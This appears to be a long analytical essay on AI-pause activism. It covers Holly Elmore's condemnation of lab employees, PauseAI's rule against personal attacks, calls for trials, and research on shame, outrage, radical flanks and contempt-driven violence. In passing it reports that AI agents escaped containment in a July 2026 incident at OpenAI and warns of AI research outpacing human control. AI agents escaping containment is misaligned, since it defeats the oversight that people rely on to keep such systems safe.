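Elmore also rejects the usual reason for taking such a job, that someone worried about AI can make a company safer from inside. She doubts that researchers have much influence on safety. She thinks they come to share their employer's outlook, and that nondisclosure agreements stop them from warning the public. In *Holly's basilisk* she calls their main excuse the "Anthropic Defense", meaning that someone worse would do the work if Anthropic did not. She objects that employees can always imagine an alternative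 bad enough to justify staying.

The claim about recruits is the easiest to check, but nobody has published the figures needed to do so. Elmore once belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that many AI safety researchers come from. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she told its members that working at an AI lab was "evil", and asked them for money. One reader replied that antagonism attracts people disillusioned with the movement. Another thought it drove away undecided people, and asked whether her donors had come from the angry posts or from earlier ones that explained the case for a pause.

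A third reader pointed out that Elmore had just accused a sympathiser of threatening not to care about AI risk. The man had worked with a member of her team on a project in favour of grassroots lobbying. People who condemn others quickly will predictably condemn some sympathisers, though one case is not enough to tell how often this happens.

In one post on that forum, Elmore told readers to wake up and accused many of them of selling out. It had a net score of only 3 after 60 votes, so opposition nearly matched support. Some of her other harsh comments scored far higher. The votes suggest that her tone divides effective altruists, but they don't measure its effect on the wider public, where PauseAI US now looks for support. Elmore has moved from San Francisco to Washington to concentrate on connecting voters with their representatives.

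Elmore told Shapira that she says many things "with more anger than would be necessary" and that her posts were not entirely calculated for their effect. So even if confrontation works in general, some of her attacks may not have been worth making.

### The case against it

PauseAI's main objection does not depend on whether condemnation works. *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, written after an attack on Sam Altman's home, says the group avoids personal attacks because it considers them unethical, not because they fail to serve its goals. The email about PauseAI US also said that attacks on character have bad results, a claim that evidence could support or refute.

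PauseAI has reason to see employees as possible allies, because its chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers are engineers and machine learning specialists who spent years in the industry before leaving over the danger. A campaign that dismissed everyone in the industry as corrupt would have included some of PauseAI's own leaders in that judgment.

People who work at AI companies can also help the movement by warning the public. PauseAI UK had a surge of new supporters in September 2026 after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, gave a warning. Shapira lists Hubinger among the people Elmore had argued with on Twitter. Newspaper readers may take Hubinger's warning more seriously because he works at Anthropic. If the movement persuaded every worried employee to leave, it would have more former employees like Coxon but no current ones like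 Hubinger to give such warnings.

Stigma may also drive out the researchers who worry most about AI risk. A commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* argued that many researchers see no risk in AI and will not leave, so individual departures can slow progress only a little. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 worry about extinction, and stigma persuades 40 per cent of the worried ones to leave but only 5 per cent of the others. The company would lose 155 people, and the share of its researchers who worry about extinction would fall from 30 to 21 per cent.

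Whether this is a bad result depends on what the 120 worried people would have done if they had stayed. If Elmore is right that they had no influence, the company has lost about a sixth of its researchers without any harm to the public, at least until it hires replacements. If they would have delayed a dangerous release or reported a hidden failure, their departure could easily do more harm than the slowdown does good. This is probably the main factual disagreement between the two sides, and neither has good evidence.

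The critics also say that a movement should leave its opponents a way out. Strategists have long advised against trapping an enemy, because people with nothing to lose fight harder. Miller and Elmore partly agree. Miller would welcome back employees who blow the whistle on their companies, though only after they have suffered intense shame. Elmore tells employees that they can still leave and do the right thing. But an engineer may not trust an offer of forgiveness from someone who has just called them evil.

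### Whether conduct and character can be separated

PauseAI's rule is hard to apply. Readers of *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* disagreed about protesters who had called Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei "reckless" in a chant. One reader cited the chant as evidence of the movement's hostility, and another thought it tame for a protest. "Reckless" can describe Amodei's conduct, but a crowd shouting "Dario Amodei, reckless!" also seems to be describing him as a person.

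Elmore's remark that working at an AI lab is evil is much harsher than the chant, but it arguably keeps to the rule because it describes the work. Calling someone a "sellout" breaks the rule because it attributes a motive. The rule therefore separates claims that outsiders can check, such as what a company released and when, from claims about someone's mind, regardless of how severe the criticism is.

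Many critics of the break thought that this asks too much. People learn about one another's character mainly by watching what they do, and it would be strange to record someone's ten broken promises and refuse to conclude that they are untrustworthy. The pause groups need to judge character more than most campaigns do, since the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race demands, for example, is worthless unless the person making it is honest. Some critics also objected to treating criticism of character as a matter of nonviolence, because insults don't injure anyone.

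One compromise is for organisations to report what people do and leave judgements of character to individuals. PauseAI could say that OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023 and that he returned as chief executive within days. A member could add, speaking only for themselves, that they do not trust him. The two are separated because members tend to repeat what their organisation says. An organisation can verify an event, but it cannot honestly claim that thousands of members share one opinion of a stranger's motives.

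Separating personal statements from an organisation's position works better for a large organisation than for a small one. PauseAI US had a staff of three when Elmore appealed for money, and most people who have heard of it probably know it through her. If she calls someone a sellout on her personal account, few readers will treat that as the private view of an employee.

Another argument for the compromise is that a false accusation against a person is harder to undo than one against a company. If PauseAI wrongly accuses Google of publishing a report late, it can issue a correction. An apology does much less for someone whom a movement has called evil, because friends and employers may already have acted on the accusation. Elmore herself complained about this kind of harm after a critic described her as a violent revolutionary, saying that the false description could lead someone to hurt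 her.

Activists can also distrust the people who run AI companies and still use what they say. In September 2026 the digital rights group Fight for the Future published *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) in response to company heads who were calling for a pause. An activist who takes this approach can quote Amodei's warnings without deciding whether he is a good man, although some people in the focus groups described earlier did not believe executives' warnings.

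PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* tells people in its own spaces to criticise ideas rather than people and to assume good faith, which is a common rule for discussions among volunteers. The rule leaves room for bluntness, and PauseAI says it does not sugarcoat its message to make it more palatable. Extending the rule to the industry is harder to defend, because a group that protests against a company for breaking its word has already stopped assuming good faith.

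### Whether to call for trials

Elmore has suggested in a post that some AI developers will end up in prison. The post's title refers to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future superintelligence punishes those who did not help to build it. In Elmore's version, the public punishes the people who helped. She imagines a disaster that kills many people but leaves most of humanity alive, after which governments agree to a pause and put the developers on trial.

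Elmore's model is the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders after the Second World War. The defendants argued that they had broken no existing law, but the court convicted many of them, some of crimes against humanity, a charge no court had tried before. Elmore expects AI developers to make the same defence and thinks it will fail, because the companies have spent years publicly describing the danger while continuing to develop AI.

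Elmore was more cautious when Shapira asked what she wanted. She rejected vigilante justice and the death penalty, and said that any court should be international. She thought it would be just to jail people for knowingly imposing such a risk, but that prosecutors might do better to offer leniency to those who helped remove the danger. She said she wanted to make employees imagine how the world would see them after a pause. Shapira, who supports PauseAI US, still disagreed. He would make dangerous development illegal and punish only those who continued after that.

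The strongest objection is to punishing people under a law that did not exist when they acted. The American Constitution forbids this, and the reason applies outside the United States too, since people can only obey laws they can know about. The name "Nuremberg" also suggests more than Elmore says she wants, because that court sentenced 12 men to death. Some critics called her proposal an indirect call for state violence.

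Supporters of prosecution reply that trials are how a society avoids violence, since the accused can answer the charges and the court can acquit them. Some supporters would use only existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment, which in many places apply even if no one has been harmed. They add that most people would find it odd for activists to say that a company may kill everyone and then oppose prosecuting it. These arguments support trials in general better than they support the comparison with Nuremberg, which calls to mind retroactive law, mass murder and hanging whether or not the speaker intends it.

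Even fair trials could create bad incentives. A graduate who thinks a job at OpenAI might lead to prison has a reason to turn it down. But the trials would follow a pause, so someone who has already worked there for five years has a reason to prevent the pause. Promising leniency to those who cooperate reduces this problem only if they believe the promise. One participant in the argument suggested leaving alone almost everything developers had done up to early September 2026 and strictly enforcing any new law after that. That would keep much of the deterrent and give current employees less to fear from a pause.

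### What research on shame suggests

Psychologists who study guilt and shame make a distinction very like PauseAI's. They define guilt as feeling bad about something one did, and shame as feeling bad about the kind of person one is. People who feel guilty tend to want to apologise or repair the damage, while people who feel ashamed more often want to hide, and may become angry and blame someone else.

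In *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez studied 476 inmates of an American jail. Those more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in their first year after release. Proneness to shame made no overall difference, because it seemed to work in two opposite ways. Inmates prone to shame were more likely to blame others for what they had done, which was linked to more reoffending. When shame did not lead to blaming others, it was linked to less reoffending.

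If AI employees respond similarly, the effect of shaming them depends on how easily they can shift the blame. They have an unusually good excuse, since each can point to rival companies, to China or to the AI race. An activist who says "your company shortened its safety tests" gives an engineer something specific to regret and perhaps to put right. Calling the engineer a sellout invites them to defend themselves by pointing to the race. The comparison is limited because the jail study measured temperament, not the effect of insults, and most inmates at least knew that society considered their acts wrong.

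Who makes the criticism matters too. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't* (2002), Matthew Hornsey and colleagues found that Australians took criticism of their country less defensively from another Australian than from a foreigner, apparently because they thought the insider meant it more constructively. People at AI companies may therefore be more receptive to former engineers at PauseAI than to Elmore. She had insider standing among effective altruists, but gave up much of it when she told them she was no longer one of them.

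Stigma can also bring the people it targets closer together. Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner reviewed research on people whose work others regard as dirty or immoral in *How Can You Do It?* (1999). They argued that such workers often build a strong shared culture, with reasons why the job is valuable and why outsiders do not understand it. Employees at AI companies who believe they are the responsible people in a dangerous race already have the beginnings of such a culture.

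An OpenAI employee who works on AI safety reacted to Miller's argument in roughly this way. The employee found the comparisons with Nazis abhorrent, said the thread gave no motivation to talk to the people making them, and likened the tactic to that of animal rights campaigners, which the employee thought had not achieved much. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's reaction and the employee, as a target of the condemnation, has a reason to say it won't work.

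Miller's claim about recruitment is better supported. In *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996), the economist Robert Frank asked final-year students at Cornell University to choose between similar jobs with different employers. Most would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes, and they wanted much higher pay to switch. A bad reputation can therefore make talented people more expensive to hire. But these choices were hypothetical, and AI companies can pay far more than most employers. Shapira put Anthropic's value at more than a trillion dollars in mid-2026, so Miller's prediction that investors would stay away had not come true by then.

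In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that shaming reduces crime when a community condemns the act, continues to respect the offender and then accepts them back. He argued that shaming that permanently marks someone as a bad person pushes them towards others marked the same way. Later tests of the theory have had mixed results. Miller's plan includes accepting people back, but not respecting them while they are being shamed. PauseAI's approach is respectful, though its shaming is perhaps too mild to be noticed.

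Together, these studies favour PauseAI's rule for changing the minds of people who already work at AI companies, and give some support to using stigma to discourage new recruits. None of the studies involved AI employees. A campaigner who addresses both groups in the same public post cannot easily use a different method for each.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, the statement cited earlier as a sign that talk of slowing down had spread through the industry. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026) and more than 1,300 in September (Fortune, 2026).

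*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI systems that do AI research might improve faster than people could understand or control them. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Besides Amodei, the signatories included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines; and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

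PauseAI could use the letter as evidence that insiders are allies. More than a thousand people publicly admitted that their employers might be about to create something they could not control. In an earlier online argument, one sceptic had doubted that even 50 lab employees would say they would rather everyone stopped. The letter did not go that far, but its signatories described the problem much as PauseAI does, as competitive pressure that no company or country can escape alone. Schulman added that he would like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. The letter would have carried far less weight if activists had driven all these people out of the industry.

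Elmore's supporters could draw the opposite conclusion from the same text. The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, not for a slowdown. None of them promised to stop work, and the passage about competitive pressure is a polite version of what she calls the Anthropic Defense. Signing also carried little personal risk, since senior executives and more than a thousand colleagues signed too. On this view, the letter shows that many employees understand the danger and keep working anyway, which makes them easier to blame.

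They might also say that pressure from activists had made employees uneasy enough to sign the letter. No direct evidence supports this, or the rival idea that respectful dialogue had persuaded them, and recent events offer a simpler explanation. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and disclosed that its AI system Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of its internal code. OpenAI made its admission about the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, a week before the letter. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) linked the letter to that incident.

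Anthropic's June announcement is probably the closer match, because both it and the letter are about AI that automates research, while the July incident was a failure to contain AI agents. Collecting more than a thousand names from competing companies may also have taken longer than a week. The incident could still have persuaded some hesitant people to sign.

Researchers could learn more by asking both the signatories and colleagues who saw the letter but refused to sign what had influenced them. They could ask whether these employees had friends among the activists, whether anyone had condemned them personally, and whether that had made them more or less willing to sign. The signatories' later actions would be even better evidence. An employee who signed in July and later testifies for a binding law would strengthen PauseAI's case for treating insiders as allies, while one who lobbies against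 such a law would strengthen Elmore's case.

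## How outrage spreads and how onlookers react to angry protest

Many more people will come across AI risk on social media than will ever meet a PauseAI volunteer with a leaflet, and what they see there depends partly on what other users share. Supporters may share an activist's angry post, and strangers may form their first opinion of the movement from it. A post that appeals to supporters can easily put strangers off.

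### Why outrage spreads

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words using a dictionary of moral words and a dictionary of emotional words, and called words that appear in both, such as "hate", "moral-emotional". Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets (17 per cent for same-sex marriage, 19 for gun control and 24 for climate change). Words that were only moral or only emotional had smaller effects or none.

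If the effect multiplies, a tweet with four moral-emotional words gets about twice as many retweets as one with none, since 1.2⁴ is 2.07. This is a modest gain, because about 70 per cent of the tweets got no retweets at all.

The kind of emotional language that spread varied by topic. In tweets about climate change, each negative moral-emotional word was associated with 31 per cent more retweets, while positive ones made no detectable difference. In tweets about same-sex marriage, which were mostly celebratory, positive words spread and negative ones reduced sharing. Outrage seems to spread well among people already upset about a subject, and AI risk is probably closer to climate change than to same-sex marriage in this respect.

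Burton, Cruz and Hahn, in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that the word counts showed anything about morality. They built a deliberately absurd model that predicted retweets from how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet, and the moral model did no better. Almost any feature can look important in a sample of hundreds of thousands of tweets.

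Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025) responded in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* with a preregistered replication on 849,266 messages, in which each moral-emotional word was associated with 15 per cent more sharing. Combining 27 studies from five laboratories gave 12 per cent. At that rate, four words would raise sharing by 57 per cent instead of doubling it. The replication makes it unlikely that the original result was a fluke, but it used the same kind of correlational data, so it can't show that the words cause the sharing. Better evidence that they do comes from the experiments in Brady and Van Bavel (2025), *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, where moral-emotional language made people more inclined to share a message.

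How far an angry post spreads may also depend on whom it blames. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, a study of Chinese social media, found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals for a controversy. When the subject was a structural problem of government, the effect was weak or even reversed. This is one study of three kinds of controversy on heavily censored platforms, but it fits Gamson's view that abstract targets diffuse indignation. It also suggests that an angry post about an executive will spread further than one about the AI race.

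Outrage may not reach new people, though. In the 2017 data, moral-emotional words increased retweets more among users who shared the author's politics than among others. The difference was 34 per cent for climate change and 20 per cent for gun control. An activist's attack on OpenAI that gets 5,000 retweets may have reached mainly people who already disliked the company.

### How users learn to be outraged

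People also express more outrage when others reward it. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, trained software to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half of these users had tweeted about the confirmation of the American judge Brett Kavanaugh, and half about an airline that dragged a passenger off an overbooked plane. When a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual, the user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day they tweeted. In two experiments with 240 people on an imitation of Twitter, praise for outrage also led people to express more of it.

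An effect of 2 or 3 per cent is small, but the researchers argue that it can add up over months, and that users with large followings may get far more than double the usual response. Likes had less effect on people who had been tweeting for longer, so a new volunteer who starts posting about AI is more likely than a veteran campaigner to learn outrage from likes, and may not notice it happening.

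Users also copy the people around them. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, likes had less effect on how much outrage people expressed, apparently because they could see what was normal without relying on likes.

Readers then overestimate how angry other users are. Researchers led by William Brady contacted people within 15 minutes of their tweeting about American politics and asked how outraged and how happy they had felt. They later showed the tweets to 650 other people. According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), these readers thought the tweeters had been more outraged than they had reported, but judged happiness more accurately. Other participants saw artificial news feeds, and those whose feeds contained more outrage thought the average user was more outraged and considered new outraged posts more appropriate.

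*A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"* (Carriere, 2026) found that the first three studies in the original paper accidentally included some duplicated data. The results held after Carriere corrected the mistake.

Overestimating anger from social media posts is a practical problem for both sides of the dispute over AI. An organiser who judges the public mood from social media will probably expect more people at a march than turn up. An engineer at Anthropic who reads activists' posts may overestimate how much they hate AI employees, and so be less willing to talk to the activists.

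### Whether people who share also act

The closest evidence on sharing and acting comes from petitions, which the pause groups use often. Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, collected 1,286,442 posts on X that linked to 24,785 Change.org petitions. They measured outrage with the same software as the previous study, and also measured agency (language about acting, such as "we act"), group identity (mainly words such as "we" and "us") and prosociality (words such as "generous"). The table shows roughly how much each outcome changed when posts about a petition used one standard deviation more of each kind of language. Brackets mark results that were not statistically significant.

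| Language in the posts | Likes | Reposts | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral outrage | +7% | +10% | (0%) |
| Agency | (−1%) | −3% | +12% |
| Group identity | (+1%) | +3% | +10% |
| Prosociality | (+1%) | (+2%) | +16% |

Outrage was associated with more sharing but not with more signatures, while the other three were associated with more signatures but little or no extra sharing. Petitions with more reposts got more signatures, so outrage had an indirect benefit of about 3 per cent. But among petitions with the same number of reposts, those shared with more outrage had about 2 per cent fewer signatures, which nearly cancelled that benefit.

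The pattern roughly fits SIMCA's predictions for identity and efficacy, if talk of action makes people feel that they can achieve something. It seems to count against anger as a motive for action, but the researchers measured the anger that people displayed when sharing a petition, not the anger that readers felt. In the British trial of AI messages, angrier readers were more likely to act. The petition data are also correlational, and people may write outraged posts about causes that are hard to win.

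One explanation for the missing signatures is that expressing outrage makes people feel they have done their part. Leach and colleagues cite laboratory games in which people who could express their outrage had less need to do anything costly about it. But they also cite research in which women who tweeted about sexism became more willing to take further action.

The psychologists Victoria Spring, Daryl Cameron and Mina Cikara defended outrage in *The Upside of Outrage* (2018). They thought researchers had studied its effects on quarrelling individuals but neglected its effects on groups that want change. Singal (2018) describes some of their evidence in *Psychologists claim outrage is getting a bad rap*. In one study, women who read that most men hold hostile sexist beliefs became angrier, and the angrier women were more likely to intend to join action for equal pay and to take part in it.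 In other research, people who had learned to calm their negative emotions became less interested in political action. Outrage did not always make people aggressive. In two experiments about a continuing conflict, it predicted more support for peaceful policies than hope did.

Spring also told Penn State, where she worked, that anger can signal that many of one's peers consider something unjust. This is a reasonable account of a crowd in a public square, but it is weaker online, where readers overestimate the anger and a few prolific users can produce most of it.

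Brady and Crockett, in *How Effective Is Online Outrage?*, accepted that outrage can motivate people but argued that a movement also has to choose its actions well. Angry people think less about long-term consequences and oversimplify complicated problems. Because posting takes almost no effort, outrage over trivial matters also competes with outrage over serious ones. They cited the fury at President Trump for insulting a former lover on Twitter while 245 migrant children were still separated from their parents. They added that crowds can use outrage to drive people out of public debate, as when racist abuse drove the actor Leslie Jones off Twitter.

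The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Spring and her co-authors show that anger can get people to take part, while Brady and Crockett doubt that social media directs that anger at the right thing. A group campaigning on AI risk could have this problem, because a rude remark by Sam Altman will usually get more attention than a clause in a bill on AI testing, even though only the clause would slow AI developers down.

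Brady and Crockett suggested checking whether the people who tweet about a march then attend it. PauseAI could do a version of this by putting a different sign-up link in each post and asking marchers which link they used. It would then know which posts brought people to the march.

### The activist's dilemma

Onlookers may dislike a protest for its tone or for what the protesters do. There is little research on tone alone. In Brady and Van Bavel's experiments, people on the same political side saw those who shared moral-emotional messages as more loyal, while people on the other side saw them as less open-minded and less worth talking to. If the same is true of AI, an angry post will improve an activist's standing within PauseAI and make it harder for them to persuade a sceptic.

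There is much more evidence about tactics. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which participants learned about protesters who behaved either moderately or extremely. The researchers defined extreme protest as action that people see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a motorway or vandalising property. The protesters included animal rights campaigners, opponents of Donald Trump and opponents of abortion.

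In all six experiments, participants supported the movement less when its members used extreme tactics. In five of them they also supported the cause less, and their own politics made little difference to this. The researchers concluded that support fell because participants thought the extreme actions immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters, and so identified with them less. Activists face a dilemma because the same actions can attract attention and put pressure on institutions, which moderate protest often fails to do.

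Most protest about AI is not extreme in this sense. A march with angry slogans harms nobody, and a hunger strike harms only the striker. Stop AI's blockades of OpenAI's doors are closer to the protests in the experiments, although they inconvenience a company's staff rather than thousands of drivers. The research is therefore stronger evidence against using blockades than against expressing anger.

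Whether attention is worth the loss of support depends on what a group needs. Suppose 100,000 people hear about a lawful march, and 2 per cent of them become supporters. A blockade makes the national news and reaches 2 million people, of whom 1 per cent become supporters and 3 per cent become opponents. The march gains 2,000 supporters, while the blockade gains 20,000 supporters and 60,000 opponents. A small group looking for volunteers might prefer the blockade, since opponents rarely act on their opposition. A group that wants a majority in a legislature should prefer the march.

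Activists also have audiences other than the public. One British PauseAI member has said that politicians ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue is so important. To answer that question, a protest has to be respectable enough for a politician to mention, but it doesn't have to persuade passers-by.

### Radical flanks

Some of Holly Elmore's defenders hope for a positive radical flank effect, in which radicals help a movement's moderates. The effect is negative if the public holds the radicals' behaviour against everyone in the movement.

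Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). They ran two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants including those in pilot studies. Participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the second group's tactics and aims could each be moderate or radical.

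Participants supported a moderate group more when a second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderates looked less radical by comparison, so participants found it easier to identify with them. Radical aims did not have this effect.

Stop AI uses radical tactics, such as blocking doors, and has a radical aim, a permanent ban. According to these experiments, only the tactics should make PauseAI look moderate. The experiments offer less support to Elmore's defenders, because calling an engineer a sellout is not a radical aim and is not much like destroying property. Nobody seems to have tested whether harsh language makes other campaigners look better.

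Participants also knew that they were reading about two separate groups, which the public often doesn't realize. Someone who sees a headline about "AI protesters" blocking a road may not know that PauseAI had nothing to do with it. If onlookers see only one movement, they can't contrast the moderates with the radicals. The findings of *The Activist's Dilemma* are then the better guide, and the radicals reduce support for everyone.

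In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British group that wants an end to new oil and gas projects, climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for several days. For a Social Change Lab study, *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

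A rise of 2.6 percentage points is small, and a United Nations climate conference in the same weeks could have raised support for environmental groups by itself. The link between support and awareness of Just Stop Oil makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people who followed the news closely would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the conference.

Social Change Lab ran polls of about 2,000 people each around the time of Just Stop Oil's protests in April 2022. It found no fall in support for climate policies, and the share of people who said they were likely to join climate activism rose from about 9 to 11 per cent. This conflicts with the experiments in which extreme protest reduced support for the cause. The most likely reason is that British adults had heard about climate change for decades, so a blocked motorway was not going to change their minds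 about it. The experiments often described groups that participants had never heard of.

A pause in AI development is still a new idea to most people, so the experiments may predict their reaction better than the climate polls do. Friends of the Earth was also already widely known before the gantry protests. PauseAI isn't widely known, so onlookers who dislike Stop AI may not know that a milder group exists.

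### When AI becomes a matter of right and wrong

As more people talk about AI in moral terms, some stop weighing its harms and benefits and come to see it as wrong in itself. Psychologists call this moralisation.

*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello with Michael Inzlicht and other colleagues, analysed American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The headlines moralised AI about as much as vaccines and genetically modified food, and they moralised it more after the launch of ChatGPT and of the image generator DALL-E.

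The team then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Few people opposed AI outright, but most of those who did said they would not change their minds even if it proved beneficial. People who moralised one use also tended to moralise the others, as if they had one attitude to AI rather than a separate opinion of each product. Some participants later did a grading task in which they could benefit from using AI. Those who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralisation used it 42 per cent less.

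Inzlicht thinks moralising is a bad way to argue about a technology. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*, he complained that conversations about AI had become "fever-pitched" and that people refuse to examine their own opinions. In a talk for Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?*, he described the moral view as a conviction that using AI is "wrong, full stop". He would prefer people to moralise as little as possible and to keep any moral judgement open to evidence. He also thinks the moralisers are a minority who get more media coverage than their numbers justify.

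The survey question is harsher on opponents than it should be, because some people who ignore consequences may be thinking clearly about something else, such as consent. An illustrator who objects that a company took her pictures without permission has no reason to change her mind when the resulting product turns out to be useful. The complaint that companies are acting "without asking" is also about consent, so benefits don't resolve it.

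The usual reply to Inzlicht is that AI companies have money, lobbyists and the attention of governments, while the public has little except the conviction that something is wrong and the willingness to act on it. On this view, a debate only about costs and benefits would favour the companies, because they would have most of the data and economists. The research on collective action gives this reply some support, since moral conviction was among the strongest specific motives for taking part. Oldemburgo de Mello grants that the companies have the resources, but she wants the moralisers to stay in the debate and be accurate, because a policymaker can easily dismiss a weak opponent who gets a fact wrong.

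Moral conviction can also make it harder for a movement to reach an agreement. In *No Compromise* (2017), the political scientist Timothy Ryan found that people with moralised opinions were more opposed to compromise, more inclined to punish politicians who compromised, and more willing to give up material gains. Stop the AI Race's conditional promise is a compromise, and so is PauseAI's offer to let companies resume once they have proved their systems safe. Supporters who think AI is wrong whatever its effects may see either one as a betrayal.

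Absolute opposition to a technology can last for decades, as it has with genetically modified food. Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin (2016) surveyed Americans some two decades after the crops went on sale and found that 64 per cent of respondents opposed them. Of those opponents, 71 per cent agreed that genetically modified food should be prohibited however great the benefits and small the risks. A group campaigning for a pause in AI development might welcome supporters this firm, but it would struggle to persuade them that the pause should ever end.

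The moralisation study was also about using AI for things like art and legal advice, whereas the pause groups object to training systems that might escape control. Someone can refuse to use a chatbot and have no opinion on extinction. People who worry about extinction also commonly use AI, which PauseAI allows its volunteers to do. Moral disgust at AI products will help the pause groups only if they can direct it towards the more powerful models that the companies build next.

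### Anger at "Big Tech" and party politics

Many people are already angry at the opposing political party, and expressing that anger on social media gets their posts shared more. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analysed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and politicians. Words about the other political side increased sharing 6.7 times as much as moral-emotional words did. Activists who want their posts to spread therefore have a strong incentive to connect AI companies with a party their followers already dislike.

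"Big Tech" is not obviously a partisan target, since American conservatives have long accused the large technology companies of censoring them, and progressives have accused them of monopoly and exploiting workers. In the wildfire research, anger at an electricity company moved people left on redistribution and right on immigration. Anger at powerful companies may make people more populist without moving them towards either party. Opposition to genetically modified food in the United States is similar, since it is highly moralised but about equally common among Democrats and Republicans.

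The main danger probably comes from who delivers the message. Voters often learn what to think about an unfamiliar issue from the politicians and organisations they trust, so a march led by Irreplaceable's progressive partners could put off conservatives who agree with its message. An angry crowd would make this worse, because people see political opponents who share outraged messages as not worth talking to.

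National polls could hide the damage done by a campaign that divides the parties. Suppose that 60 per cent of Democrats and 60 per cent of Republicans support a pause, and that the two parties are the same size. A campaign that raises the first figure to 80 and lowers the second to 40 leaves overall support at 60 per cent. But Republican politicians would go from having most of their own voters in favour of a pause to having most of them against it.

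This matters a great deal for PauseAI because it wants an international treaty. Under the US Constitution, two-thirds of the senators present must vote for a treaty, and neither party has held two-thirds of the seats since the 1960s. An ordinary law may need fewer votes, but the next government can repeal it, and a pause that lasts only until an election would give companies little reason to change their plans.

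AI risk does not seem to have become a party issue yet. In the focus groups in the summer of 2026, conservatives and liberals supported the same six policies. A group that wants to keep it that way could accuse particular companies of specific failures, as PauseAI did with Google's late safety report, because voters of either party can be angry about a broken promise. The group could also ask speakers from both parties to make the accusation, and check whether support among each party's voters rises or falls after a march.

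## When anger turns to contempt and violence

The marches, petitions and hunger strikes described so far were peaceful. But police have twice investigated someone with links to an activist group, once over threats against OpenAI and once over an attack on its chief executive's home. Some critics blame the movement's talk of extinction. Psychologists who study political violence have focused more on contempt for opponents and loss of faith in peaceful methods, but their evidence comes from other movements and some of it conflicts.

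### How contempt differs from anger

Psychologists call collective action normative if it follows the rules of the wider society, as a petition or a lawful march does, and non-normative if it breaks them. Blocking a motorway is therefore non-normative even if everyone in the activist group approves of it. Non-normative action can be nonviolent, like a blockade, or violent, like a bombing. PauseAI rejects all illegal action, while Stop AI accepts it if it is nonviolent.

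Tausch and colleagues asked whether the motives behind peaceful protest also lead people to break the rules, and they expected contempt to matter more than anger. They drew on earlier work by the psychologists Fischer and Roseman, who found that angry people usually want to change someone's behaviour and eventually repair the relationship. Contempt often develops when anger goes unresolved and people feel they have no control over the offender. They then decide that the offender is simply bad, and they no longer want to reconcile. An activist whom AI companies have ignored for years could easily move from anger to contempt in this way.

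The researchers surveyed 332 students in the German state of Hessen during protests against tuition fees, 156 Muslim students in India about the disadvantages Muslims face there, and 466 Muslims in Britain about British policy towards Muslim countries. The table shows how strongly anger, contempt and belief in success each predicted people's willingness to act, or their support for others who did, with the other two held constant. The figures are in standard deviations, and brackets mark results that were not statistically significant.

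| Group and type of action | Anger | Contempt | Belief in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| German students, peaceful protest | 0.40 | (−0.03) | 0.29 |
| German students, blockades and disruption | 0.24 | (about 0.1) | (about 0.1) |
| German students, violence | (−0.03) | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| Indian Muslims, violence | (−0.10) | 0.29 | (−0.11) |
| British Muslims, peaceful protest | 0.35 | (−0.01) | 0.09 (borderline) |
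| British Muslims, violence against soldiers | 0.27 | 0.14 | −0.11 |
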